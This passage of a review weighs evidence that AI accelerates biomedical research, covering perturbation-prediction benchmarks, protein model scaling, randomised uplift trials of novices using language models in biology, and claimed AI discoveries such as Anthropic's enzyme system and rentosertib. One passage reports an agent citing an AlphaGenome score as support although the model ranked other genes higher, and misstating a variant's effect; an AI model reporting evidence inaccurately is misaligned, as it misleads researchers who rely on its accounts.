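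Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diversity by Design* that this kind of artefact explains why predicting the average does so well. Many of the same researchers then tested the metrics in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a preprint that led to a 2026 article in Nature Biotechnology. They call a metric well calibrated if it clearly separates an uninformative prediction from a very good one. Across 14 datasets and 13 metrics, squared error often failed this test, while weighted and rank-based metrics passed. On the metrics that passed, deep models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear baseline. In some cases they also beat the additive baseline for pairs of genes.

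Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tried other metrics and got the same overall result. But one of these was a correlation between predicted and measured changes, and the later work found that correlations of this type are often poorly calibrated.

A badly chosen metric can also make a deep model look better than it is. Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, reports that GEARS's predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with measured gene activity on 509 unseen perturbations. Any one perturbation leaves most genes unchanged, so a model can score well by predicting the gene activity of an unperturbed cell. When Gao correlated only the changes, GEARS scored 0.076 and a baseline that predicts the average response scored 0.267. This is a single-author preprint, and Gao acknowledges that such scores depend heavily on how one defines a change.

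Gao also tried averaging the measured responses of the training perturbations most similar to each test case. This scored 0.592 when Gao chose those perturbations using the true test responses, but 0.211 when Gao chose them using GEARS's predictions. The training data therefore contained useful information that GEARS failed to use, so missing measurements were only part of the problem.

The choice of data matters as much as the metric. *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested a baseline that predicts each gene will respond the way it did most often in the training data. Its accuracy was between 0.62 and 0.80 on curated benchmarks but fell sharply on the full data.

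Whether deep models predict better than simple baselines is still disputed. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, also considers the question open and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use. A laboratory that wants 20 genes to test for the resistant tumour mostly needs a good ranking, so the relevant results are the rank-based ones, which favour deep models. A laboratory that wants to replace the experiment needs the whole response to be predicted correctly, and the evidence that deep models can do this is much weaker. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) reports that foundation models scored in the same range as simple predictors, and that every method lost most of its accuracy on perturbations whose effects were unlike any in the training data.

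### Whether larger models keep improving

Language models predict text better as they get larger. Protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids, also improve with size, both at that task and at predicting protein structure. Many researchers expected larger models to be better at predicting the effects of mutations as well.

*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that protein language models predict fitness best at a moderate size. Among six ESM2 models tested on 154 experiments, the one with 650 million parameters beat those with 3 billion and 15 billion. In another family, xTrimoPGLM, the model with 3 billion parameters beat those with 10 billion and 100 billion.

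Their explanation starts from how researchers score a mutation. They compare the probability the model gives to the mutated protein with the probability it gives to the natural one:

score = log p(mutated protein) − log p(natural protein)

A model that has learned nothing gives every amino acid the same probability, so every mutation scores zero. If a model instead gives the natural amino acid almost all of the probability at every position, every mutation scores as extremely harmful. In both cases, the scores don't separate harmful mutations from harmless ones. Larger models tend to assign higher probability to the natural sequence, and past a point this makes their scores less useful.

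The effect is clear in PTEN, a protein that normally restrains tumour growth. In experiments, about 20% of its mutations were harmful. The 150-million-parameter model reproduced this split, and its scores correlated with measured effects on cell growth at 0.55. The correlation was below 0.3 for both the smallest and largest models.

This limit applies to one way of using the models and may not last. Hou and colleagues found that models of all sizes did about equally well on proteins they assigned a moderate probability. A developer who could control that probability might therefore remove the decline, but that alone would not make larger models better than medium-sized ones.

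Protein designers often want to combine several mutations, and larger models have not helped much there either. Talpir and Fleishman (2026), in *Simple baselines rival protein language models in mutation-dense design of function tasks*, tested whether models could extrapolate from proteins with few mutations to proteins with many. The protein language models performed about the same regardless of design or size, and none consistently beat conventional methods. Talpir and Fleishman suggest building knowledge of physics and structure into the models. DeWitt Lab's *Additivity is all you need?* (2026) examined MULTI-evolve, a neural network that its developers presented as learning how mutations interact. Ranking single mutations and combining the best ones reproduced its results.

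Models of DNA have a similar record. Orvieto (2026), in *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?*, cites evidence that large pretrained genome models offer no substantial advantage over older methods on major tasks in gene regulation. He recommends architectures designed for DNA, but his own group, which builds them, reports only minor improvements so far. According to Cai and colleagues, Enformer predicts gene regulation well across the genome but often gets the direction wrong when predicting how activity differs between people. A 2026 preprint reports the same gap in AlphaGenome, a newer model.

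Richer inputs have helped more. GPN-MSA, a DNA model that also receives matching sequences from 100 vertebrate species, outperforms models that receive only one sequence at a time. Cai and colleagues conclude that new types of data, and model designs suited to them, may improve biological models more than size alone. They attribute present failures to causes including uncollected data, training that doesn't reward learning cause and effect, and misleading tests. They regard these weaknesses as features of an early stage, so their review doesn't support a permanent upper bound on what such models can do.

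### Replies to the unmeasured-data argument

One reply is that AI can combine data that are now scattered. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with more than 600 models. For each unseen gene, its main method finds similar genes that experimenters have already altered and averages the measured responses. The choice of similar genes depends on the source of each gene's description, such as its DNA, its activity in cells or the proteins it interacts with.

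The ten best descriptions came from prior knowledge, including databases of protein interactions and written summaries of what each gene does. In leukaemia cells, the best one closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average response and the limit set by experimental error. Cole and colleagues also saw little benefit on the smaller dataset of gene pairs that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used, so too little data may partly explain the earlier failure.

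The researchers work at GenBio AI, which develops some of the models in the comparison, though the description that performed best used a public database of protein interactions. Their result is good evidence that existing knowledge can partly replace a missing experiment when predicting the effects of new genes in cell lines already studied. For drugs, no description convincingly beat the crude baselines at predicting the size of the response, although some helped predict which genes would respond.

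Another reply is that a general language model can run specialised models and make up for what each one lacks. Cai and colleagues describe a test of BioReason, which feeds the output of a DNA model into a language model. The task was to judge from a DNA sequence whether a mutation causes disease. The language model was right 49% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a DNA model called Evo 2. But in a later check, BioReason was just as accurate when its biological inputs were shuffled, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reading the DNA.

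Cai and colleagues also describe an agent that used AlphaGenome to find which gene links a DNA variant to cholesterol. The agent identified the right gene, SORT1, and cited its AlphaGenome score as evidence, but AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher. The agent's answer also described the variant as lowering SORT1's activity, although experiments show that the variant raises it. SORT1's role was already in the literature, so the right answer doesn't show that the agent could have identified the gene from the data.

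The most direct reply to the argument is that AI can choose better experiments. In the example of protein A, a system that couldn't tell the diagrams apart could still recommend lowering A. There is some evidence that models can suggest useful experiments. Geneformer, for instance, proposed targets for a heart-muscle disease, and laboratory work then supported them. Such cases don't show that a model reaches the answer with fewer experiments than a good scientist would. Cai and colleagues list as a future direction laboratories in which a model chooses each round of experiments and robots run them. They note that people still ran the experiments in recent prominent studies of AI agents.

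### Data that money can buy

Some of the missing data could be produced within months if somebody paid for the work. For example, a company could alter thousands of genes in resistant breast tumour cells and measure the responses in parallel. Transformer reports that some firms already run experiments in bulk to create training data, and that investors look for companies with new ways to produce datasets that nobody has. An upper bound that assumes such data will stay missing is therefore weak unless there are good reasons to think nobody will pay for them.

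The usefulness of old records is harder to judge. Laboratories hold large amounts of data in notebooks and on obsolete disks, often without the details needed to use them. The chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer, doubts that anyone can clean them up. Language models might make the cleaning much easier, but they can't restore a variable that nobody recorded.

Other data take years to collect because the outcome being measured takes years to happen. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that studies ageing, gives the example of a primate's lifespan. More money buys more animals, but they don't age any faster. Likewise, enrolling ten times as many breast cancer patients gives a more precise five-year remission rate, but doesn't produce it any sooner.

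An early sign that reliably predicted remission, such as a substance in the blood, would shorten the wait, and AI might help find one. But as Transformer points out, showing that the sign is reliable requires results from trials that run at today's pace. Stored samples from patients with known outcomes could provide some of that evidence immediately, if someone kept the right samples.

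## Controlled trials of people using language models in biology

A laboratory looking for the breast cancer drug would want to know about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than a control group does without one. Two preprints from February 2026 measured uplift in biology and seem to disagree. In one, novices with language models were no more likely to finish a set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. In the other, novices with models had about four times the odds of answering hard biology questions correctly. Both teams wanted to know whether models could help untrained people misuse biology. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes the two studies as the most rigorous attempts yet to study that risk by experiment. The tasks are also relevant to ordinary research because cancer laboratories use many of the same basic skills.

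### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. Everyone first had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but nobody taught them any biology. The researchers gave them goals without instructions, so participants had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

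The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
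| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no difference. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the group with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes this result weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

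People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The 21 steps are not independent evidence, though, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at the earlier ones.

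### What four against five can show

Only four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. If one more person had finished in the first group and one fewer in the second, the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish, which meant they needed about 75 people in each group for 90% power. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they or the outside forecasters had expected. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, about 12% of people with models would have finished, and the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models had tripled the odds, that chance would have been 73%.

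Five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to finish for the result to be significant under the researchers' chosen test. Ten finishers, nearly twice the internet group's rate, would still have been a null result. The data are therefore compatible with models either cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

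The trial is more informative about the absolute difference. The 95% interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better, which excludes the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had planned for. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to finish the core tasks within eight weeks, but poor evidence on whether models doubled a small chance of finishing.

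Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but five tasks are a small sample for generalising to a typical task.

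### Eight tests on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with and without language models on tasks that involved no physical samples. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with science backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one long problem each, either with models or without. People had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those using models could consult several and compare their answers.

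Models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The reported figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as "4.16× more accurate". Starting from 5%, multiplying the odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which is 3.6 times the original. Converted to a ratio of accuracies in the same way, the 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 becomes roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The printed interval begins just above the end of the wet-lab interval, but the converted one overlaps it slightly.

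On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without language models and 27.7% with them, which is above the experts' average of about 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably overstates how well the novices did relative to them. Models didn't help on a long virology problem, where people scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had already done the literature search for that problem by giving every participant the key paper, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

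Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2% and novices with models 25.3%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. However, a few participants had found questions from that exam online, so the exception is doubtful.

The large overall effect is hard to attribute to chance, but all the written and multiple-choice answers came from ten people. Some of them may have had practice prompting models, so other novices might benefit less.

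### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Zhang and colleagues scored each question or problem separately, while the main outcome in the laboratory required success at three tasks. Comparing single tasks removes that difference, but the estimate is still 1.42 in the laboratory and about 3.6 on the computer. A larger trial or a finer measure could reveal any benefit that all-or-nothing scoring hid, even if the models don't improve.

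A more important difference is what participants had to produce. In the computer study, a novice could submit a model's answer unchanged. In the laboratory, the answer was at most a plan, which someone then had to carry out with living cells and unfamiliar equipment.

#### Hand skill or bad advice

Biologists often attribute failures like these to a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by doing experiments. Both groups in the wet-lab trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. If hand skill was the main obstacle, a model that writes better text will help only a little. Novices would still need more practice, or a system that could watch and correct them.

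Over half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. The group with models had more trouble assembling DNA, even though much of the planning for that task takes place on a computer.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 77 people with models, 60 began the DNA task and 56 appeared to have requested the right materials. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a workable plan in their last attempt. The success rate among those 29, the only people who could have succeeded, was 41%.

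The true effect of a good plan is probably smaller than this suggests, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Seventeen people failed despite having a workable plan, so the practical work was still a serious obstacle. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished, or 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group. This calculation is optimistic and covers only one task, but it shows how much the success rate could rise with better advice, even if nobody's bench skills improved.

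Bad advice is a limitation of particular models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and respond better to poorly written requests. A forecaster who attributed the whole null result to participants' lack of manual skill would therefore expect too little from later models.

The label "tacit knowledge" also makes the two explanations hard to separate. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) points out that people use the label for any know-how an experiment requires. Some of that know-how is judgement, which a written test can measure. *BenchBench-Protocol* reports that models themselves do worse on questions that depend on which approach an expert would consider best.

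#### Practice with the models and time in the laboratory

Many participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. In the wet-lab trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), notes that such trials measure a model and its user together. In the computer study, models did well when working alone, which also suggests that people were limiting what the models could achieve. If so, uplift could grow as people gain experience or get better software, even with the same models.

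People who used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because participants who were stuck may have asked for more help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about patients in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, where they note that a model's near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams may not carry over to the people who ask it for advice.

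Eight weeks may also have been too short. Participants worked on several tasks at once and could not begin the RNA task until the 23rd session. More time would probably have raised completion rates in both groups, but it is unclear whether it would have widened the gap between them. People with models were further along when the trial ended, but the others might have caught up. If the gap would have grown with time, the trial understated what even the 2025 models could do.

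### Trained scientists, robots and newer models

Neither study tested the kind of people who would develop the breast cancer drug. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can use models better because they recognise wrong answers and know what to ask next. On routine tasks, however, experts have less room to improve. If a trained biologist already succeeds nine times in ten, an assistant can raise the success rate by at most a factor of 1.11. Any larger benefit would have to come from faster work or better decisions, such as which target to pursue, and the wet-lab trial did not test such decisions.

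Trials with professionals are also harder to run because, as the METR post explains, expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. According to Hong and colleagues, most public studies of people using models in biology have covered written planning or finding information. No randomised wet-lab trial with professional researchers appears to have come out yet.

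The wet-lab trial also can't show what models would add to a laboratory with robots, because its participants did everything by hand. Robots could remove the need for manual skill, but they would carry out a bad plan as accurately as a good one. Simulations don't answer this question either. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator in their cloning benchmark cannot reproduce all the variation in materials, handling and cell growth in real experiments.

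Developers release new models faster than researchers can run such trials. Four leading models came out during the wet-lab trial, according to the METR post, which proposes a new trial about every six months. The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models by late November 2026, and Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work that month.

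Recent tests have mostly examined models working without people. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's newest model can carry out alone. Neither test compares people working at the bench with and without a model.

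## Reported discoveries by AI systems in biomedical research

Because there are no trials of professional scientists, people who say that AI already makes discoveries mostly cite individual cases. One confirmed case is enough to raise the lower bound on what later systems will do. But people announcing these discoveries often credit the system with more than the experiments confirmed, and they seldom discuss failures at length. How much a case raises the lower bound depends on how much of the work people did, what the laboratory tests showed and who ran them.

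### Nanobodies from a team of agents

Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, used language-model agents to design nanobodies against recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments that stick to a particular protein. One agent led the project, others took the roles of specialists such as an immunologist, and a critic agent looked for errors. A human researcher gave what the preprint calls high-level feedback.

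According to a scholarly commentary, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, the agents started from four known nanobodies and looked for useful mutations. They scored mutations with a protein language model, predicted the resulting structures with a version of AlphaFold and refined them with Rosetta, an older modelling program. The agents' own contribution was to choose these tools, connect them and rank the results, which gave 92 designs.

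The design work took a few days. The laboratory of John Pak, one of the paper's two senior authors, then tested the designs, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists' get the job*. Two of them, about 2%, looked promising. A mutant of one known nanobody gained the ability to bind the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and a mutant of another gained the ability to bind JN.1. Bacteria produced the nanobodies at high levels, so the difficulty was evidently in binding the new variants, not in making the proteins.

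Some accounts of the work overstate its results. Stanford University (2025) describes the agents' task as finding a better way to create a vaccine, but a nanobody is not a vaccine. The commentary concludes that such systems can "autonomously generate and validate functional therapeutic molecules", although people did the validation. Binding also doesn't show that a nanobody stops infection, let alone that it helps a patient. The study does show that agents can assemble a working design process from existing tools in a few days. Two hits are too few to show whether the agents chose mutations better than a simple ranking method would have.

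### Protein binders with a count of attempts

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (August 2026) is more informative because it gives a success rate. Two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed proteins to bind 15 targets, with little human help beyond the first prompt. Over 20% of the designs worked, but the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so the average is a poor guide to the success rate for a new target.

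The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports that two outside laboratories tested Claude's protein binder designs and that Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets. Success on a target requires only one working design, so it is much easier than getting any particular design to work. If each design independently has a 20% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has a 99% chance of finding at least one that binds.

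Anthropic mostly chose targets that protein designers already use as benchmarks, so the results can be compared with published ones. This choice makes it unclear how much the models relied on published work, although Anthropic also included two newer targets.

Adaptyv Bio, the company behind one of the benchmarks, expects that in such work a general model will plan the campaign, specialised models will design and check the molecules, and an automated laboratory will measure them. This arrangement would help the breast cancer project once researchers knew which protein to bind, but it would not identify that protein.

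### A model that directs robots

People ran the experiments in both of those cases. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a case in which GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory to try to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins with the contents of broken-open cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. People still prepared and loaded materials and supervised the work.

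The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and reduced the cost of making one standard fluorescent protein by about 40% compared with the best earlier method. This raises the lower bound on what AI can do in optimisation, where the goal is to improve a number and each attempt takes little work. Nearly all the mixtures were worse than the best one. That hardly mattered here, but it would in a search for a tumour target, where each attempt can take months of work with mice. Both companies had a commercial interest in the result, and the savings may be smaller for other proteins.

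### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an odd pattern of repeated DNA. The technical report is *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues.

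People told Claude to search a huge database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* says that 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent then found a repeating pattern in the DNA beside one of the enzyme genes, investigated it and filed a report for the scientists.

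Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis. If all 950 agents ran the whole time, they used about 20,000 agent-hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. The speed therefore came from running many agents at once, and no agent needed to be faster than an expert.

The laboratory results are modest. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists reexamined data from a 2022 experiment on a virus that infects bacteria and found that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNAs again. They have not shown that the supposed enzyme copies anything, or that it uses these RNAs.

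Dario Amodei said the system might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Scripps News quotes Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, as saying that the preliminary results don't demonstrate gene editing. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that the pattern exists and that cells make RNA from it. The other 19 candidates on Anthropic's shortlist weren't necessarily failures, since some may be real systems that biologists already know or find less interesting.

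### Who found it first

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a Copenhagen computational biologist who had studied the enzymes for four years, questioned whether Claude had made the discovery on its own. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work.

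In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the related RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 experiment. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

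According to Scripps News, Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He suggested that his material might have reached the model through training, or that Anthropic's scientists might have supplied more prior knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He thinks the second explanation is more likely. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Experts who know which enzyme family is likely to contain surprises have already done part of the work.

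The lower bound depends on which account is right:

- If Claude had no help from Mestre's drafts, an LLM-based system can notice an unpublished pattern in raw DNA and judge that it is worth reporting.
- If the drafts were in its training data, the system may only have recognised something it had already learned about.
- If the scientists steered the search closely, the result shows what experts can do with many agents, which is still useful but less than the announcement claimed.

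Yoon and colleagues have some evidence for the first account. Records of the agents' work show that Claude examined the DNA directly and remarked on the repeats. The researchers also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Claude therefore probably saw the pattern in the data, but earlier exposure to a description of it could still have made it seem important. A better test would be to repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded anything.

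The speeds are also hard to compare fairly because Mestre's four years included studying the system after he had found it, while Claude's 21 hours covered only the search. Other groups may have been close to the same discovery. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

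Google's AI co-scientist is a system of language-model agents that proposes hypotheses. In February 2025, Google reported that the system had taken two days to explain how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread between species of bacteria, which a team at Imperial College London had spent years working out and had not yet published. The explanation was that the DNA uses tails from different viruses to get into new cells. New Scientist then reported that the system had received a 2023 paper in which the same team had already said that this DNA takes tails from viruses. The system still had to make the last step, from tails of viruses inside the same cell to tails found outside it. The Imperial team had confirmed the answer by experiment, so the case is good evidence that a system can complete a nearly finished argument, but weaker evidence that it could have begun one.

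### Rentosertib

The cases above stop at laboratory results. Rentosertib has gone further in development than any other drug for which developers credit AI with both choosing the target and designing the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The company's software selected a protein called TNIK as the target and generated candidate molecules. People made and tested the compounds and ran the trials. The software consisted largely of specialised models, so the drug is limited evidence about general language models.

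*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), published in Nature Medicine, reports a 12-week trial at 22 sites in China. Investigators randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses of the inhibitor. The main outcome was safety, and the share of patients with side effects was similar across the groups. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after breathing in fully.

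| Group | Patients | Average change in lung capacity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) |
| Highest once-daily dose | 18 | +98.4 ml (10.9 to 185.9) |

The difference is about 119 ml in favour of the drug. Combining the two intervals gives a rough range for the difference, from 11 ml worse than placebo to 248 ml better, so chance could explain it. The dose in the table is also the best of three, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The trial doesn't establish that rentosertib works, but it is a good reason to run a larger one. It does raise the lower bound in one respect, by showing that a molecule designed this way for a target chosen this way can produce an encouraging result in a randomised trial in patients.

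### Has a regulator approved an AI-discovered drug?

Enterprise DNA (2026), a business website, states that no AI-discovered drug had full approval from the FDA, the US drug regulator, as of August 2026. The site is not an authority on medicines, but Transformer also reported that no AI-discovered drug was on the market. Whether these claims are true depends on what counts as discovery.

| What AI must have done | Example | How far it got |
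|---|---|---|
| Found a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib for COVID-19 | FDA approval for this use in May 2022 |
| Helped design a new molecule, alongside other computer methods | Zasocitinib for psoriasis | Successful phase 3 trials, reported in December 2025 |
| Chosen the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib | Phase 2a trial, published in 2025 |
| Done both with a system built on a general language model | None of the cases above | No trial in patients |

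Under the broadest definition of discovery, AI had made one in biomedical research by 2022. Early in the pandemic, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's AI tools to search a large network of biomedical facts for approved drugs that might help against COVID-19, and they proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Large trials by others later found that it reduced deaths among patients hospitalized with the disease. But chemists had designed the drug years earlier without this software, and doctors already knew its side effects. Finding a new use for it was a real contribution, but a much smaller one than inventing it.

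Zasocitinib is harder to classify. Its developers relied heavily on simulations of how molecules fit together, a method that predates the current wave of AI, but they also used machine learning. If regulators approve it, some people will call it the first AI-discovered drug and others will disagree, even though both sides agree on how it was developed.

Anyone betting that an "AI-discovered drug" will be approved by 2030 should therefore define the term first. The last two rows are the most relevant to the breast cancer project, which needs both a new target and a new molecule.

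### Successes without a denominator

A list of discoveries shows what is possible but not how often it happens. Suppose 500 laboratories each ask a system for a target in a resistant tumour, and each has a 1% chance of getting one that is confirmed in animals. On average, five will succeed. If only the successful laboratories publish, readers see about five discoveries, the same number they would see if ten laboratories had tried and half had succeeded. A laboratory deciding whether to spend a year on a system's suggestion needs to know whether the success rate is closer to 1% or 50%.

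Many lists of AI successes include BenevolentAI's work on baricitinib. Such lists leave out the company's eczema treatment, BEN-2293, which failed to relieve itching or inflammation in a 2023 trial. Lists of discoveries made by people also leave out failures, so neither kind of list can show whether AI improves the odds of success.

Clinical trials offer a better count, because many developers announce a trial before they know the result. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, a rate above the industry average. In phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average. With so few molecules, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The phase 1 result suggests that these methods produce molecules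 that people can tolerate, but it is little evidence of whether the methods choose better targets.

The protein-binder study and the Virtual Lab both reported the total number of designs tested. But a developer might still run several such projects and announce only the best. Registering each project before it starts, as investigators do with clinical trials, would make this selection visible.

### How much the lack of approvals counts

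Drug trials take so long that a drug proposed in 2025 would almost certainly still be unapproved in late 2026, however good the AI system that proposed it. The lack of approved drugs is therefore weak evidence about the ability of current systems, although critics sometimes judge them by it. If the chance of seeing no approvals is 99.9% when current systems are excellent at finding drugs and 100% when they are useless, seeing none should barely change anyone's estimate of how good they are.

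The lack of a new AI-designed drug on the market is stronger evidence against older methods than against current ones. DSP-1181, which the company Exscientia helped design with AI, entered its first trial in 2020, and its developer had dropped it by 2022. Several other companies started AI programmes in the 2010s, so if those early methods had made development dramatically faster or more reliable, one of their new molecules might well have reached the market by now. That none has is some evidence against the strongest claims people made for the methods at the time. To apply this evidence to current systems, a forecaster would have to argue that the old programmes failed for a reason that still holds, such as poorly chosen targets. The phase 2 results are consistent with that explanation, but they cover only ten molecules, too few to confirm it.

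## Models of how fast research can go

Even if an AI system chose the right tumour target on its first day, researchers would still have to wait for cells to grow and tumours to shrink, and to see whether patients stayed well. A bound based on these waits assumes that they will stay as long as they are now, but not that AI will keep failing at anything.

### A formula for research time

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimate the length of a project with a short formula:

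Total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

Compressible time is the part of a project that gets shorter if a person or machine works faster. Non-compressible time is set by biology, such as the weeks a cell culture needs to grow. The model divides a project into nine tasks and treats only one, running the experiments, as physical. The other eight, from reading the literature to publishing the paper, count as cognitive.

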